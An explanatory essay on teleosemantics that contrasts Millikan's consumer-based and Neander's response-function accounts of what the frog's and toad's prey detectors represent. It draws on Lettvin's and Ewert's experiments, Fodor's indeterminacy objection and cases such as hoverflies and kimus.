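# Millikan and Neander on What a Detector Represents, and What This Means for Labelling Features in Neural Networks

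## The frog, the fly and the problem of what a detector represents

A frog snaps at a passing fly, and it snaps in the same way at a small pellet moving across its view. In both cases some state of the frog's visual system triggers the snap. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s about whether that state represents a fly, food, or only something small, dark and moving. The case has become a standard test for teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on the biological functions of the relevant parts of the animal. A part's function is roughly what natural selection preserved it for doing.

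Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), built two of the most developed theories of this kind. Both explain functions by past selection, although Mendelovici and Bourget note in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* that Neander leaves some room for other accounts of function. They disagree about what the frog's detector represents. According to Millikan's theory, it represents frog food, because the snap helps the frog only if food is there. According to Neander's, it represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system can respond to.

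### What the electrode picked up

The frog example in philosophy comes from a neurophysiology paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve of the leopard frog. They chose an animal with simple feeding habits. A frog will starve surrounded by food if the food doesn't move, and it will leap at any small moving object, including a dangled scrap of meat.

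Lettvin and colleagues held the frog against a cork platform under a moist cloth, which kept it still, opened a small flap of bone, and slid a fine metal electrode in among the nerve fibres. They placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across and matte grey on the inside, around the eye. They attached small magnets to disks, strips and other objects, and moved these over the inner surface with a larger magnet on the outside. For each fibre, they first looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity. They then looked for the aspect of that stimulus that, when held fixed, kept the response nearly the same while everything else varied.

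The fibres fell into four main groups. One responds to sharp contrast, one to moving edges and one to dimming. Philosophers care about the remaining group, which the paper calls net convexity detectors. Such a fibre fires when a small dark object, about three degrees of visual angle or less, enters its patch of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to the straight edge of a large object. When the experimenters moved a dark square eight degrees wide through a seven-degree patch, the fibre responded well if a corner led but not at all if an edge led. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response.

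In another test they waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, as a frog would see them, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object over the still picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together.

Near the end of the paper, Lettvin and colleagues admit they are tempted to call the net convexity detectors "bug perceivers". The recordings fit both names equally well, but the first describes the stimulus that drives the fibres and the second describes what the frog gains from having them.

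Philosophers simplify this biology a good deal. The fibres run from the retina to the tectum, the main visual centre of the frog's brain. Lettvin and colleagues found cells deeper in the tectum that behaved quite differently, with receptive fields more than 30 degrees across. In the philosophical literature, "the frog's signal" therefore means whatever state along this route triggers the snap, which need not be the firing of any one fibre in the optic nerve. The puzzle remains despite this simplification, because it arises again for any cell further in.

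### Content, error and function

In this debate, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is the condition that has to hold for it to be right. Martinez, in a review of *A Mark of the Mental*, likewise identifies contents, to a first approximation, with correctness conditions. On a cold, sunny morning, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false, because the two beliefs have different correctness conditions.

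Many scientists use the word "represent" more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a usage, fairly common in machine learning, in which an internal state represents anything it reliably correlates with. This is useful for some purposes, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. It also implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and it gives most states too many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that fires when a bright patch lies next to a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of surface texture, and correlation gives no reason to pick one of these as the cell's content.

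A simple causal theory, on which a representation stands for whatever causes it, also fails. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in bad light and takes it for a cat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the theory cannot describe her mistake, because the fox caused her "cat" state and so foxes are among the things the state stands for. The state's content becomes "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan correct. The same reasoning turns any would-be error into a correct representation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or".

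If the correlational view is revised so that a signal represents its strongest correlate, the content moves towards the eye and away from anything a frog could eat. The frog's signal probably correlates most strongly with the pattern of light on the retina, which is present whenever the signal is, whether a fly or a pellet cast it.

Teleosemantics appeals to functions because a part can have a function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we can call the gland damaged. Most of these theories adopt the etiological account, on which a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led selection to preserve the type. Neander's 1991 definition ties function to what those earlier parts contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors. Some versions count only recent selection,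 so a penguin's flippers do not keep the function of flight. The standard a function sets is a historical fact, not a moral one, and proponents hope that facts of the same sort can ground the difference between correct and incorrect representation.

The producer of a representation is the system that makes it, and the consumer is the system that acts on it. Each has its own functions. In the frog, the producer is the visual system, and the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that aim and shoot the tongue.

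In 1986 Fred Dretske applied the idea to an even simpler organism, looking for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake". Certain ocean bacteria die in oxygen-rich water. They carry tiny internal magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby makes them swim up to their deaths. This looks like a misrepresentation of where the safe water is, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the case, Dretske saw that one could just as plausibly say the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. On that description, the bacteria died even though the signal contained no error.

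### Fodor's problem

In 1990, Fodor used the frog to turn this kind of worry into a general objection. Suppose, unrealistically, that the flies in the frog's native pond are exactly the small, dark, moving things there. Then snapping at flies helped ancestral frogs on exactly the same occasions as snapping at small, dark, moving things. A biologist could say either that selection gave the frog a fly detector or that it gave the frog a detector of small, dark, moving things, and the history of successful and unsuccessful snaps would support both descriptions. If the content depends on which description someone chooses, the theory has not explained content in natural terms, because choosing a description requires a mind.

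In Fodor's pond the two properties always occur together, so the choice of content does not affect how often the frog is right. It does when one property occurs without the other. In an invented example, a laboratory frog snaps 100 times, 80 times at flies and 20 times at pellets that an experimenter drags past it. All 100 targets are small, dark and moving. The frog's visual system makes no errors if the content of its signal is that something small, dark and moving is there, but it makes 20 if the content is that frog food is there. A closer look at the electrode recordings would not change either number, because the frog and the recordings are the same under both counts.

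The two counts also put the fault in different places. On the first, the frog's vision worked properly every time, and the frog was unlucky in its surroundings. On the second, its vision was wrong one time in five. If the tank also held ten edible flies sitting motionless on the floor, the frog would ignore them. If the signal is about food, we can say that the detector missed ten meals, but if it is about small moving things, the detector missed nothing. The count of 0 holds only for this tank. If a fault in the frog's brain set off the signal in front of a large looming hand, that would be an error on either reading.

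The pellets illustrate the difference in content but don't create it. Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that pellets played no part in the evolutionary circumstances that fixed the function. The worry that the function might be to detect "a fly or a pellet" applies equally to "a fly or a flying pig", and such gerrymandered properties are a puzzle for philosophy in general. The problem specific to teleosemantics concerns properties that the ancestral flies really had.

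Fodor's opponents have a reply to part of this problem. Selection *for* a property is a causal notion. The heart's pumping and thumping always occur together, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so the heart's function is to pump and the thumping is a by-product. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that philosophers have mostly accepted this point. *Darwin and Disjunction* draws a related reply from foraging theory, arguing that a state looks like a solution to a problem posed by selection only under certain descriptions of what it represents, so not every description that fits the same objects will do. For the frog, the causal reply arguably rules out "fly" in the zoologist's sense as what the detector represents, since a beetle with the same looks and nutrients would have served equally well.

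### A chain of effects

The reply does not settle whether the detector represents food or small, dark, moving things, because both played a causal role in its selection. Neander explained why in 1995 with an example about antelopes. Suppose selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. It lets the antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. There they are better fed, more resistant to disease, quicker to escape predators and more attractive to mates, so they survive and leave more offspring. Raising oxygen uptake seems the natural answer to what the altered haemoglobin's function is, but every later step also helped to explain why selection favoured the trait. Each step came about by means of the one before, and none is a by-product like the thump of the heart.

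The frog's detector has a history with the same structure. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, get nutrients from them, and so survive and breed. Selection favoured the detector because of this whole sequence. The prey's appearance matters at the first step and its food value at the third, and we can't tell which step determines the content from the claim that content depends on function alone.

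This makes the problem harder than Fodor's. His version needs a pond where the small dark moving things are exactly the flies, and a defender can object that no such pond exists. The problem of the chain doesn't need that assumption. Even if half the small dark specks in the pond are drifting seeds, the detector still helped frogs survive by responding to specks and thereby feeding them, and both facts are part of the explanation of why frogs have it.

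In 1993 Nicholas Agar proposed something close to the view that the signal represents everything on the list, giving it the content "small, dark, moving frog food". In the example of the 100 snaps, that content gives 20 errors, the same as plain "frog food". Artiga objects that the list has no obvious end, since it also mattered to selection that the prey was free of poison and that eating it raised the frog's fitness. A content that included all of this would be definite, but no scientist would attribute it to a frog. It is also easy for a theory to provide definite contents, since, as Neander once remarked, a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would have no problem with indeterminacy.

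Others, including Daniel Dennett and more recently Karl Bergman, accept that the frog's signal has no single content. Bergman argues that this indeterminacy is mild, more like the vagueness of an ordinary word than a total absence of meaning, and that there are good reasons to think it does not spread to human beliefs. This position is reasonable for frogs, but it is less clear that it can be confined to them. Artiga raises the same puzzle for a set of dragonfly neurons that fire only when a target of about one or two degrees crosses the right part of the visual field in the right direction. These neurons then steer the insect to its prey with a success rate of about 95 percent. Human brains also contain many unconscious, mechanical states of this sort, and cognitive scientists routinely assign definite contents to them. If the frog's signal has no definite content because its function covers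 a chain of effects, those assignments are in doubt for the same reason, unless a theory can give principled grounds for reading the content from one step in the chain.

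## Millikan: content is what the user of the signal needs to be true

Millikan picks out one step in the chain by looking at the consumer. In her theory, every representation is a message from a producer to a consumer. Natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together so that, as *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes, each normally depends on the other doing its job. The content of the message is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way its ancestors did.

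### From the tongue back to the food

In the frog, the consumer of the signal is the tongue mechanism. Hitting small targets helped ancestral frogs only when it got them fed, so the mechanism's function is to supply the frog with food. The signal's content depends on what match between signal and world helps explain why some snaps fed ancestral frogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the match was that a signal for a certain place and time corresponded to something a frog could eat there and then. The content is therefore roughly "frog food here, now".

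Millikan identifies normal conditions by looking only at the successful snaps, however rare they were. A condition is normal if it held on those occasions and helps explain how the mechanism did its job. If nine in ten ancestral snaps had caught nothing edible, the successful ones would still explain why frogs have the mechanism, and the presence of food would still be the normal condition.

But the food was also small, dark and moving on those occasions, so the derivation needs a reason to leave these properties out. Artiga makes the reason explicit. We take it as given that the signal occurred, and ask what else explains why the snap succeeded. The fly's darkness helped set off the signal, but once the signal had occurred, a pale fly in the same spot would have been just as good a meal. The snap's success still depended on the fly's food value. Much of the dispute with Neander is about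 this step, because anyone who asks instead why the signal occurred will include darkness and motion in the content.

Millikan's description of what the frog's state represents changed over time. According to Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, she wrote in 1990 that the state should correspond to the presence of "an edible bug", and in 1991 that it means "frog food". A frog that leaps at a dangled scrap of meat is mistaken if the state is about bugs, but right if it is about food. Withrington thinks the theory supports the later wording, since catching bugs helped frogs only because bugs are nutritious.

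### Mapping rules

The words "here, now" come from another part of Millikan's theory. A rule assigns contents to a whole family of signals, and each signal gets its content from its place in the family.

Her simplest example is a beaver that slaps its tail on the water when it notices danger, which makes nearby beavers dive for cover. Here the producer and consumers of the signal are whole animals. Diving helped ancestral beavers when there was danger at the place and time of the splash, and otherwise it wasted energy. So by the rule, a splash at place *l* and time *t* represents danger at that place and time.

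The honey bee's waggle dance has more parts that can vary. A returning bee makes a waggling run whose length and direction affect where the watching bees look for nectar. Suppose, for simplicity, that each second of waggling stands for one kilometre. A three-second run then represents nectar three kilometres away, and if the nectar is only two kilometres away, the dance is wrong by a kilometre. The rule also gives content to a dance of a length and direction that no bee has performed before, because the systematic match between dances and nectar that explains the success of ancestral bees also covers the new dance.

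The frog's signals are closer to the beaver's. If we assume the frog's signals differ from one another only in when they occur and which place they concern, the rule maps each one to the presence of frog food at that place and time.

### What the producer contributes

Many philosophers call this a consumer theory. They take Millikan to hold that a state needs a producer to count as a representation, but that the consumer alone fixes its content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Millikan rejects this reading, although passages in her early writings suggest it. In one such passage, from 1989, she wrote that the producing side must pay "undivided attention to the language of its consumer" (quoted in Bergman 2021, *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*).

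Her later work gives the producer of the signal a larger role. It relies on natural signs, such as the tracks that quail leave. In one wood these tracks are a sign of quail, but in the next wood identical tracks may be left by pheasants and be a sign of them instead. An animal can learn from such signs as long as it stays where they are reliable. By 2017 Millikan was arguing that a representation produced in the normal way always carries natural information about its content.

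Millikan does not conclude that carrying information is the representation's function. Functions are effects, but whether a signal carries information about food depends on what caused the signal. In 2007 the philosopher Nicholas Shea argued that the theory needed an extra input condition requiring simple representations to correlate with what they represent. Otherwise, in Shea's view, their truth could not explain why behaviour succeeds. Millikan answered that natural information does explain the inputs to simple representational systems, but that we don't need to mention it when we explain a successful action by the truth of the representation that guided it. If a frog gets a meal because it snapped where there was food, the presence of the food explains the meal, however the frog detected it.

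### The reply to Fodor

Millikan has returned to the frog many times, as late as 2024 in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*. In 2021 she answered Fodor's claim that the signal might equally well mean "black particle here now". The argument for that content is that, where frogs hunt, a black particle moving in the right way is probably a fly, so a frog that swallows such particles will probably swallow flies. Millikan objects that this explains the frog's success only statistically, and that her theory requires a causal explanation. For comparison, if most of the cartons on the top shelf of a fridge contain milk, pouring from one into your tea will probably whiten it, but because of the milk and not because of where the carton was kept.

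Millikan also makes the smaller point that a mechanism can fail without being broken, because conditions were wrong for it. Defenders of "black particle" as the content note that nothing in the frog is broken when it swallows a pellet, but that doesn't show that the signal was true.

The reply works well against "black particle" as an explanation of how a snap feeds a frog. It works less well against the problem of the chain of effects, because the particle's blackness caused the signal. To exclude blackness, Millikan has to assume that content should explain the consumer's success once a signal has arrived. That assumption is reasonable for someone who thinks representations exist to guide their users, but Fodor's problem doesn't require anyone to accept it. Requiring a causal explanation also leaves more than one candidate for the content because, as Artiga points out, being nutritious,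 free of poison and small enough all helped to cause the consumer's success.

### Room for error, and contents at a distance

The theory makes mistakes easy to describe. A frog that snaps at a pellet has a false signal, even if every part of its brain is working as it should. The signal also need not have been reliable. In Dretske's early work, a signal carried information about something only if the probability of that thing, given the signal, was 1. Millikan objected that no animal could learn about the world from signs that had to meet this standard. Her own theory requires only that the signal and the food coincided often enough for the tongue mechanism to have benefited frogs overall.

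The theory also explains why the signal is about something in the pond and not about the light on the frog's retina, since frogs never got food from that light. The same reasoning resolves Dretske's case of the magnetic bacteria. Their ancestors benefited from reaching water with little oxygen, so the magnets' pull represents the direction of that water, and the bar magnet does produce an error.

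### Oxygen

Frogs needed oxygen in the air and roughly normal gravity, as well as food, to benefit from a snap. If content includes everything the consumer needed, the frog's signal seems to represent the oxygen level as well.

Bergman uses the mapping rule to restrict content to conditions that differ from one signal in the family to the next. A signal for the left of the visual field requires food on the left, and a signal for the right requires food on the right, but both require the same oxygen, so oxygen is not part of the content. Another way to restrict content is to use what Millikan calls the least detailed normal explanation. A complete explanation of how the tongue mechanism fed ancestral frogs would include gravity, whereas the least detailed one includes only the factors especially relevant to the success.

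Both answers seem good enough for oxygen and gravity, but poison is a harder case. Whether the thing on the left is poisonous doesn't depend on whether the thing on the right is, so this condition varies from signal to signal, and Bergman's restriction does not remove it. Poison also seems too relevant to the frog's meal to count as background.

### Infertile hoverflies and nearby crows

Neander based her 1995 objection on conditions of this kind. A male hoverfly chases passing females, and Millikan had taken his detector to represent female hoverflies. But chasing a female produced offspring only if she was fertile and lived long enough to lay her eggs. Neander argued that if content is whatever had to hold for the consumer to succeed, the signal should represent something like "fertile females that will not be eaten soon", and a male who chases an infertile female has made an error. Similarly,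 snapping at a fly didn't help a frog if the fly was infected or a nearby crow was about to eat the frog, so the frog's signal should represent uninfected food with no crow nearby.

Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, illustrates where this leads with an imaginary creature, Democritus, which grabs any orange, round thing near it. Most of these things are peaches, but a peach does Democritus good only if it is also nutritious, free of poison and far from predators. If the content includes every such condition, it becomes "something good for Democritus". Withrington finds the same problem in real signals. Vervet monkeys give a special call when they see a leopard, and Millikan takes the call to be about leopards. But running up a tree saved a monkey's life only if the leopard was hunting, so by the same reasoning the call should be about leopards that are hungry or have cubs to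 feed.

David Papineau, who has a related theory, has tried to stop this slide by looking only at what the consumer does without help from other systems. He says the frog's tongue mechanism has the specific function of catching flying insects. Bergman asks why the function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog checks for poison.

Millikan's own answer appeals to the system that produces the signal. The male hoverfly's signal could represent fertile females only if his visual system had the function of producing signals that match fertile females, and it could have that function only if it were sensitive to natural signs of fertility. She argues that nothing in the light that reaches his eye carries the information that a female is fertile, or that no bat will eat her before she lays. The frog likewise has no available sign that a fly is free of infection.

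Martínez replies that the detectors are sensitive to these things in the relevant sense. Martínez counts a detector as indicating a property if the property's presence raises the probability that the detector fires, and if this is no accident. This requires little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 small moving things pass a male hoverfly. Of these, 100 are females of his species, and 80 of the females are fertile. His detector fires at every female and at 100 of the other things. It fires at 20 percent of everything that passes but at 100 percent of the fertile females, and this is no accident, because it responds to how they look. It therefore indicates fertile females by this definition.

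Millikan could use a stricter test that requires the detector to respond differently to fertile and infertile females. The hoverfly's detector fails that test, since it fires at all 100. But a frog's detector also responds the same way to a fly and to a pellet that looks and moves like one, so a test strict enough to rule out "fertile females" would also rule out "frog food". This seems to be the theory's most serious difficulty, because the looser test allows the contents that Neander finds absurd and the stricter one excludes the content that Millikan wants.

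### The kimus

Paul Pietroski's 1992 objection uses imaginary animals called kimus. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a certain brain state in response to red. These mutants enjoy the state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection preserves the mechanism only because the kimus on the hill escape them. In Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore represents a place without snorfs, and no state of the kimu's brain represents red.

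Pietroski finds this hard to believe. A living kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one standing in front of it. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorfs, the kimus will walk eagerly towards it.

The flag is weaker evidence than it looks, because an animal that wrongly believed the area around the flag was free of snorfs would also walk towards it. The kimus' complete inability to recognise a snorf is stronger evidence, because even seeing one could not correct their mistake about the flag.

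Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorfs in a certain direction, and argues that we should separate the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it. She suggests that a tortoise can think "chow this way" even though nutritiousness is invisible and so cannot cause the state in its visual system. If a state can represent nutritiousness without being caused by it, a state can represent the absence of snorfs in the same way. The tortoise example may not persuade anyone who doubts that simple animals represent food as food. But people plainly do think about properties they can't see, and a theory that ties content to visible causes has to explain how.

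Carolyn Price, whose theory is close to Millikan's, supports the same verdict with a different argument. She holds that we ascribe contents to animals to make sense of what they do, and that a desire to avoid snorfs is a better reason for climbing a hill every morning than a desire to see something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives two possible replies. Wanting to see red may be reason enough, just as people climb hills for the view. Contents also may not have to make behaviour look reasonable, particularly in sciences that aim to explain how an animal's perception works.

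Withrington objects that Millikan's verdicts are inconsistent. Millikan holds that the kimu's state represents the absence of snorfs, which kimus cannot recognise, but denies that the hoverfly's signal represents fertility, which hoverflies cannot recognise either. Millikan could reply that red is a natural sign of the absence of snorfs, because the places with red in them were the places without snorfs, whereas nothing the male hoverfly sees distinguishes fertile females from infertile ones. But the hoverfly's signal distinguishes fertile females from most of the other things that fly past. Millikan therefore needs a rule about which alternatives a detector has to tell apart, and the rule would have to allow the frog's signal to represent food even though the frog cannot tell a fly from a well-made pellet.

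## Neander: content is what the detector was selected to respond to

Millikan's theory works backwards from a toad's successful snap at prey, whereas Neander starts with the things that cause the detector to fire and asks which of them it was selected to respond to. The main evidence comes from toads, and *A Mark of the Mental* devotes a chapter to how they catch prey.

### Cardboard worms

Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises experiments that began in the early 1960s. A black cardboard shape circled a common toad at constant speed against a white background, while the experimenters counted how often the toad turned towards it. They varied the shape's extent along and across its direction of motion, first separately and then together. Toads turned towards a small shape more often when it was stretched along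 its path, up to a limit, but lost interest when it was stretched across its path.

Ewert's laboratory called a strip moving lengthwise a "worm" and one moving broadside an "anti-worm". The same horizontal strip was a worm that attracted toads when it moved horizontally, and an anti-worm that did not when it moved vertically, so toads were responding to the relation between shape and motion. They show this preference once they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught any prey, which suggests that selection rather than learning produced it.

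T5.2 cells in the toad's optic tectum have the same preference. In freely moving toads, a strip moving lengthwise made such a cell fire rapidly, and the toad turned towards the strip just after the firing peaked. When the strip moved broadside, the cell fired once or twice and the toad sat still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells triggered prey-catching even when no prey was present.

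Collier (2018) describes the wiring behind this in *Seeing Past Causes*. Other cells in the tectum excite the T5.2 cells, and cells in a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus, inhibit them. The thalamic cells respond best to large shapes and to shapes elongated across their direction of movement, so they silence the T5.2 cells when an anti-worm goes by. After Ewert's group destroyed this part of the thalamus, the T5.2 cells and the toads no longer distinguished worms from anti-worms. The toads tried to catch anything that moved and stopped fleeing from threats.

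### Three candidates

In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) considers three things a burst of T5.2 firing might represent: that the target is worm-like, that it is prey, or that it is food. "Worm-like" here refers only to size, shape and motion. A cricket, a millipede or (for a large toad) a small mouse can be worm-like, but a stunned worm pulled broadside on a string is not.

Neander uses two of the cases below, the cardboard strip and the stunned cricket, to distinguish between the candidates. This report adds the strip of meat, based on the dangled scrap that a frog will leap at.

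| What sets off the firing | If the content is "worm-like" | If the content is "prey" | If the content is "food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live millipede walking past | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | Correct | Error | Error |
| A strip of meat pulled lengthwise | Correct | Error | Correct |
| A stunned cricket pulled broadside past a toad with thalamic damage | Error | Correct | Correct |

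Neander's answer is "worm-like", the toad's version of "small, dark and moving". "Worm-like" is shorthand. Collier notes that the cells also respond well to small moving squares with sides up to 43 percent of the width of the toad's snout.

### Two principles about perception

Neander first argues for this answer without relying on a theory of content. Her argument uses two principles, which *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2020) sets out. The first is that a perceptual system can represent only what it is normally causally sensitive to. The second is that the brain has to extract visual content from the retina by further processing. The retina carries information about shapes, places and movements, and the brain has to work out any hidden property, such as food value, from these.

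According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream theories of vision also hold that the brain represents the surface features of objects before any deeper properties that matter to survival. Millikan's theory seems to reverse this order, because it implies that in the simplest cases perception represents only the deeper property.

The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* shows why the order matters. It tastes bad to toads, and Collier does not count it as toad prey, but it makes T5.2 cells fire and the toad tries to catch it. We can explain how the circuit produces this response by saying that the cells pick out worm-like things, but not by saying that they pick out prey.

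### The causal rule

The theory rests on what Neander calls response functions. A system responds to C when C causes it to produce R, and it has the function of doing so if selection favoured it for being disposed to respond that way. Neander thus gets around Millikan's point that functions are effects, since producing R is an effect of the system and C is what causes it.

Under the causal rule, R represents C if a perceptual system has the function of responding to C by producing R. If selection favoured a visual system partly because red things put it into a certain state, that state represents red.

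Small, dark, moving things cause the frog's visual system to produce the signal that triggers the snap. Selection favoured frogs with this disposition because such things were nutritious often enough. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving.

On Neander's account, nutrition is not part of the content for two reasons. The first is that a cause produces its effect through only some of its properties. Collier illustrates this with a brown millipede that makes a toad's T5.2 cells fire. The cells would still have fired if the animal had been another colour, had not been a millipede or had not been prey, but they would not have fired if it had not been worm-like. The second reason is that selection can only favour a disposition that some ancestors had. No ancestral frog's eye responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured frogs for responding to it, although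 the food value of flies does explain why the eye's response spread.

By the same reasoning, the frog's signal doesn't represent its prey as free of infection, the hoverfly's doesn't represent the female as fertile, and the kimu's represents red. Neander avoids the overly detailed contents that are a problem for Millikan's theory by asking why the signal occurred.

### Why the content is not on the retina

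The causal rule alone gives the frog's signal too many contents. A fly affects the frog's brain through reflected light and a small moving patch on the retina, and selection favoured frogs for responding to those as well. Neander adds a distality principle to choose one content. Suppose selection favoured a system for responding both to C and to something nearer to the system in the causal chain. The system's state represents C if selection favoured the response to the nearer thing as a means of responding to C, and not the other way round. Frogs respond to objects in the pond by responding to patches on the retina, so the signal represents the object rather than the patch.

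This reasoning does not extend to food, even though responding to small dark things was a means of getting fed. The principle applies only when choosing among things the system has the function of responding to. Getting fed is a benefit of the response, and the causal rule has already excluded nutrition.

Neander adds a rule for contents that never occurred during selection. Some perceptual systems produce inner states whose similarities mirror the similarities among outer things. In such a system, a state represents the outer item in the matching place in the order, even if no ancestor met that item. The rule resembles Millikan's treatment of new bee dances but is less exact, because Neander allows the inner order to distort the outer distances. In *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Mendelovici and Bourget imagine a system with five states for acceleration. Selection has fixed the first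 as 0 metres per second squared, the second as up to 1, and the fifth as more than 5, but the third and fourth states never occurred during selection. Many ways of dividing the range from 1 to 5 fit this history, so the rule does not settle what those two states represent.

These rules apply only to nonconceptual sensory-perceptual representations, the states that perceptual systems produce without using concepts. Neander doesn't claim that a person who thinks about food is thinking about small, dark, moving things. Neander hopes that most other contents derive in some way from perceptual ones.

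### Is there enough room for error?

According to Neander, a frog that snaps at pellets all day makes no perceptual mistake. Her theory still allows for misrepresentation, though early writers on teleosemantics assumed that such a theory would make it impossible. Frogs with thalamic damage snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs, and their signals are then false. The damaged toad in the table that goes after a stunned cricket is also in error, even though it may get a meal.

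Neander's theory allows for errors in healthy brains as well as damaged ones, and it would be odd if it didn't. For example, a person's "red" state misrepresents when a contrast illusion triggers it while they are looking at something grey. A theory of content has to make error possible, but it doesn't have to make error common. The objection therefore seems weak unless there is an independent reason to think the frog is wrong about the pellet.

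Millikan and others have also objected that some representations cannot be caused by what they represent. Tomorrow's events, for example, cannot cause today's thoughts about them. Such thoughts are outside the theory's scope, so they don't refute it, but Neander still needs to explain how contents that depend on causes give rise to contents that don't.

### Causes further out

The distality principle has drawn more criticism than the rest of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether it is consistent with the causal rule. The frog's visual system, for example, has the function of responding to patches on the retina, so by the causal rule alone the signal represents those patches, and the distality principle has to override that result. Peter Schulte argues that the two are consistent. This seems right, since one rule can supply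 several candidates and the other can pick one of them.

Schulte's own objection is harder to answer. The principle moves content outwards along the causal chain, and it may not stop at the surface of the object. According to Withrington, Schulte notes that the hidden causes of a visible cue may also count as things the system has the function of responding to. In an invented example, an animal avoids rotten meat by its smell. Bacteria make the molecules that reach its nose, so the animal responds to the bacteria by responding to the molecules. The smell would then represent bacteria. Unwanted results like this may arise in real cases of smell, and Schulte has proposed a modified theory to avoid them.

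The word "moving" raises a separate difficulty. E. J. Green argues that, under Neander's causal requirement, a detector of something moving from one region to the next would represent only something in one region and then something in another. If that is correct, even "small, dark and moving" attributes too much content to the frog's signal.

### Signs that are not effects

Todd Ganson argues that the brain estimates the distance of objects partly from visual cues that are statistically but not causally related to distance, and that Neander cannot explain how the resulting states represent distance.

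Collier makes a similar point with a barometer. A fall in air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle is a guide to the storm even though the storm doesn't move it. Collier therefore replaces causation with probability, so that a state carries information about a condition if the condition is more or less likely given that state. Suppose that prey is in front of a toad 10 percent of the time overall but 70 percent of the time when its T5.2 cells fire (both figures are invented). The firing then carries information about prey, although being prey is not the property that causes the cells to fire.

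In Collier's theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with. T5.2 firing has two contents, "worm-like" and "prey", and Collier argues that scientists need both. The first explains how the circuit processes what the eye receives. The second explains the toad's behaviour, because trying to catch something makes sense only if it is prey. If a cardboard strip triggered the firing, it would correctly represent the strip as worm-like but misrepresent it as prey.

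This is an attractive way to divide the work, but a test based on probability seems to allow more than these two contents. T5.2 firing also makes it more likely that something nutritious is there, and selection favoured that connection too. Collier would need another reason to stop at prey, and Neander designed her causal requirement to set such a limit.

### Colours, and what counts as evidence

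Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that Neander's theory explains the familiar phenomenon that *A Mark of the Mental* begins with, which we find in tasting coffee or imagining a walk on Mars. According to the theory, a perception of red represents a way in which surfaces reflect light. But red looks more like violet than like yellow, whereas red surfaces reflect light more like yellow surfaces than like violet ones. They conclude that colour perception represents colours as they appear to us, and that the theory describes only the unconscious states that cognitive science posits. Neander accepts that colour perceptions represent reflectances, and allows that colour words and concepts may have other contents.

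This objection matters for human experience, but it has less force for toads, since toads cannot report how a worm looks to them. Their other criticism is that the principle of causal sensitivity is itself close to a causal theory of content, so it cannot serve as neutral evidence for one. Millikan has no reason to accept the principle, because she thinks that a state can represent nutritiousness without being caused by it. The remaining support for Neander is the claim that scientists who study toads ascribe contents like "worm-like" to them.

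### Shape, food or prey?

*Frogs recognize prey* (Withrington 2024) proposes a theory that combines parts of Neander's and Millikan's. In later work on animal communication, Withrington argues that Neander has misread the science. Ewert describes a toad as taking an artificial stimulus "as a prey animal". David Ingle, whose work Schulte cites, studied how frogs recognise "food" and explained that this meant picking out suitable prey. In such studies, the animal recognises the prey itself by its shape and motion, and the ability evolved because prey provides nutrition.

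Ewert's summary gives this reading only partial support. Ewert prefers to call the T5.2 cells "prey-detectors" rather than "worm detectors", on the grounds that their output measures how probably a stimulus fits the "figural prey category". Ewert's experiments define that category by the shapes that toads pursue, and a cardboard strip belongs to it. "Prey" in this sense is close to what Neander means by "worm-like". The scientists' vocabulary therefore doesn't settle the question, but it counts against "nutritious", since Withrington has not found any description in this literature of frogs or toads recognising something as nutritious.

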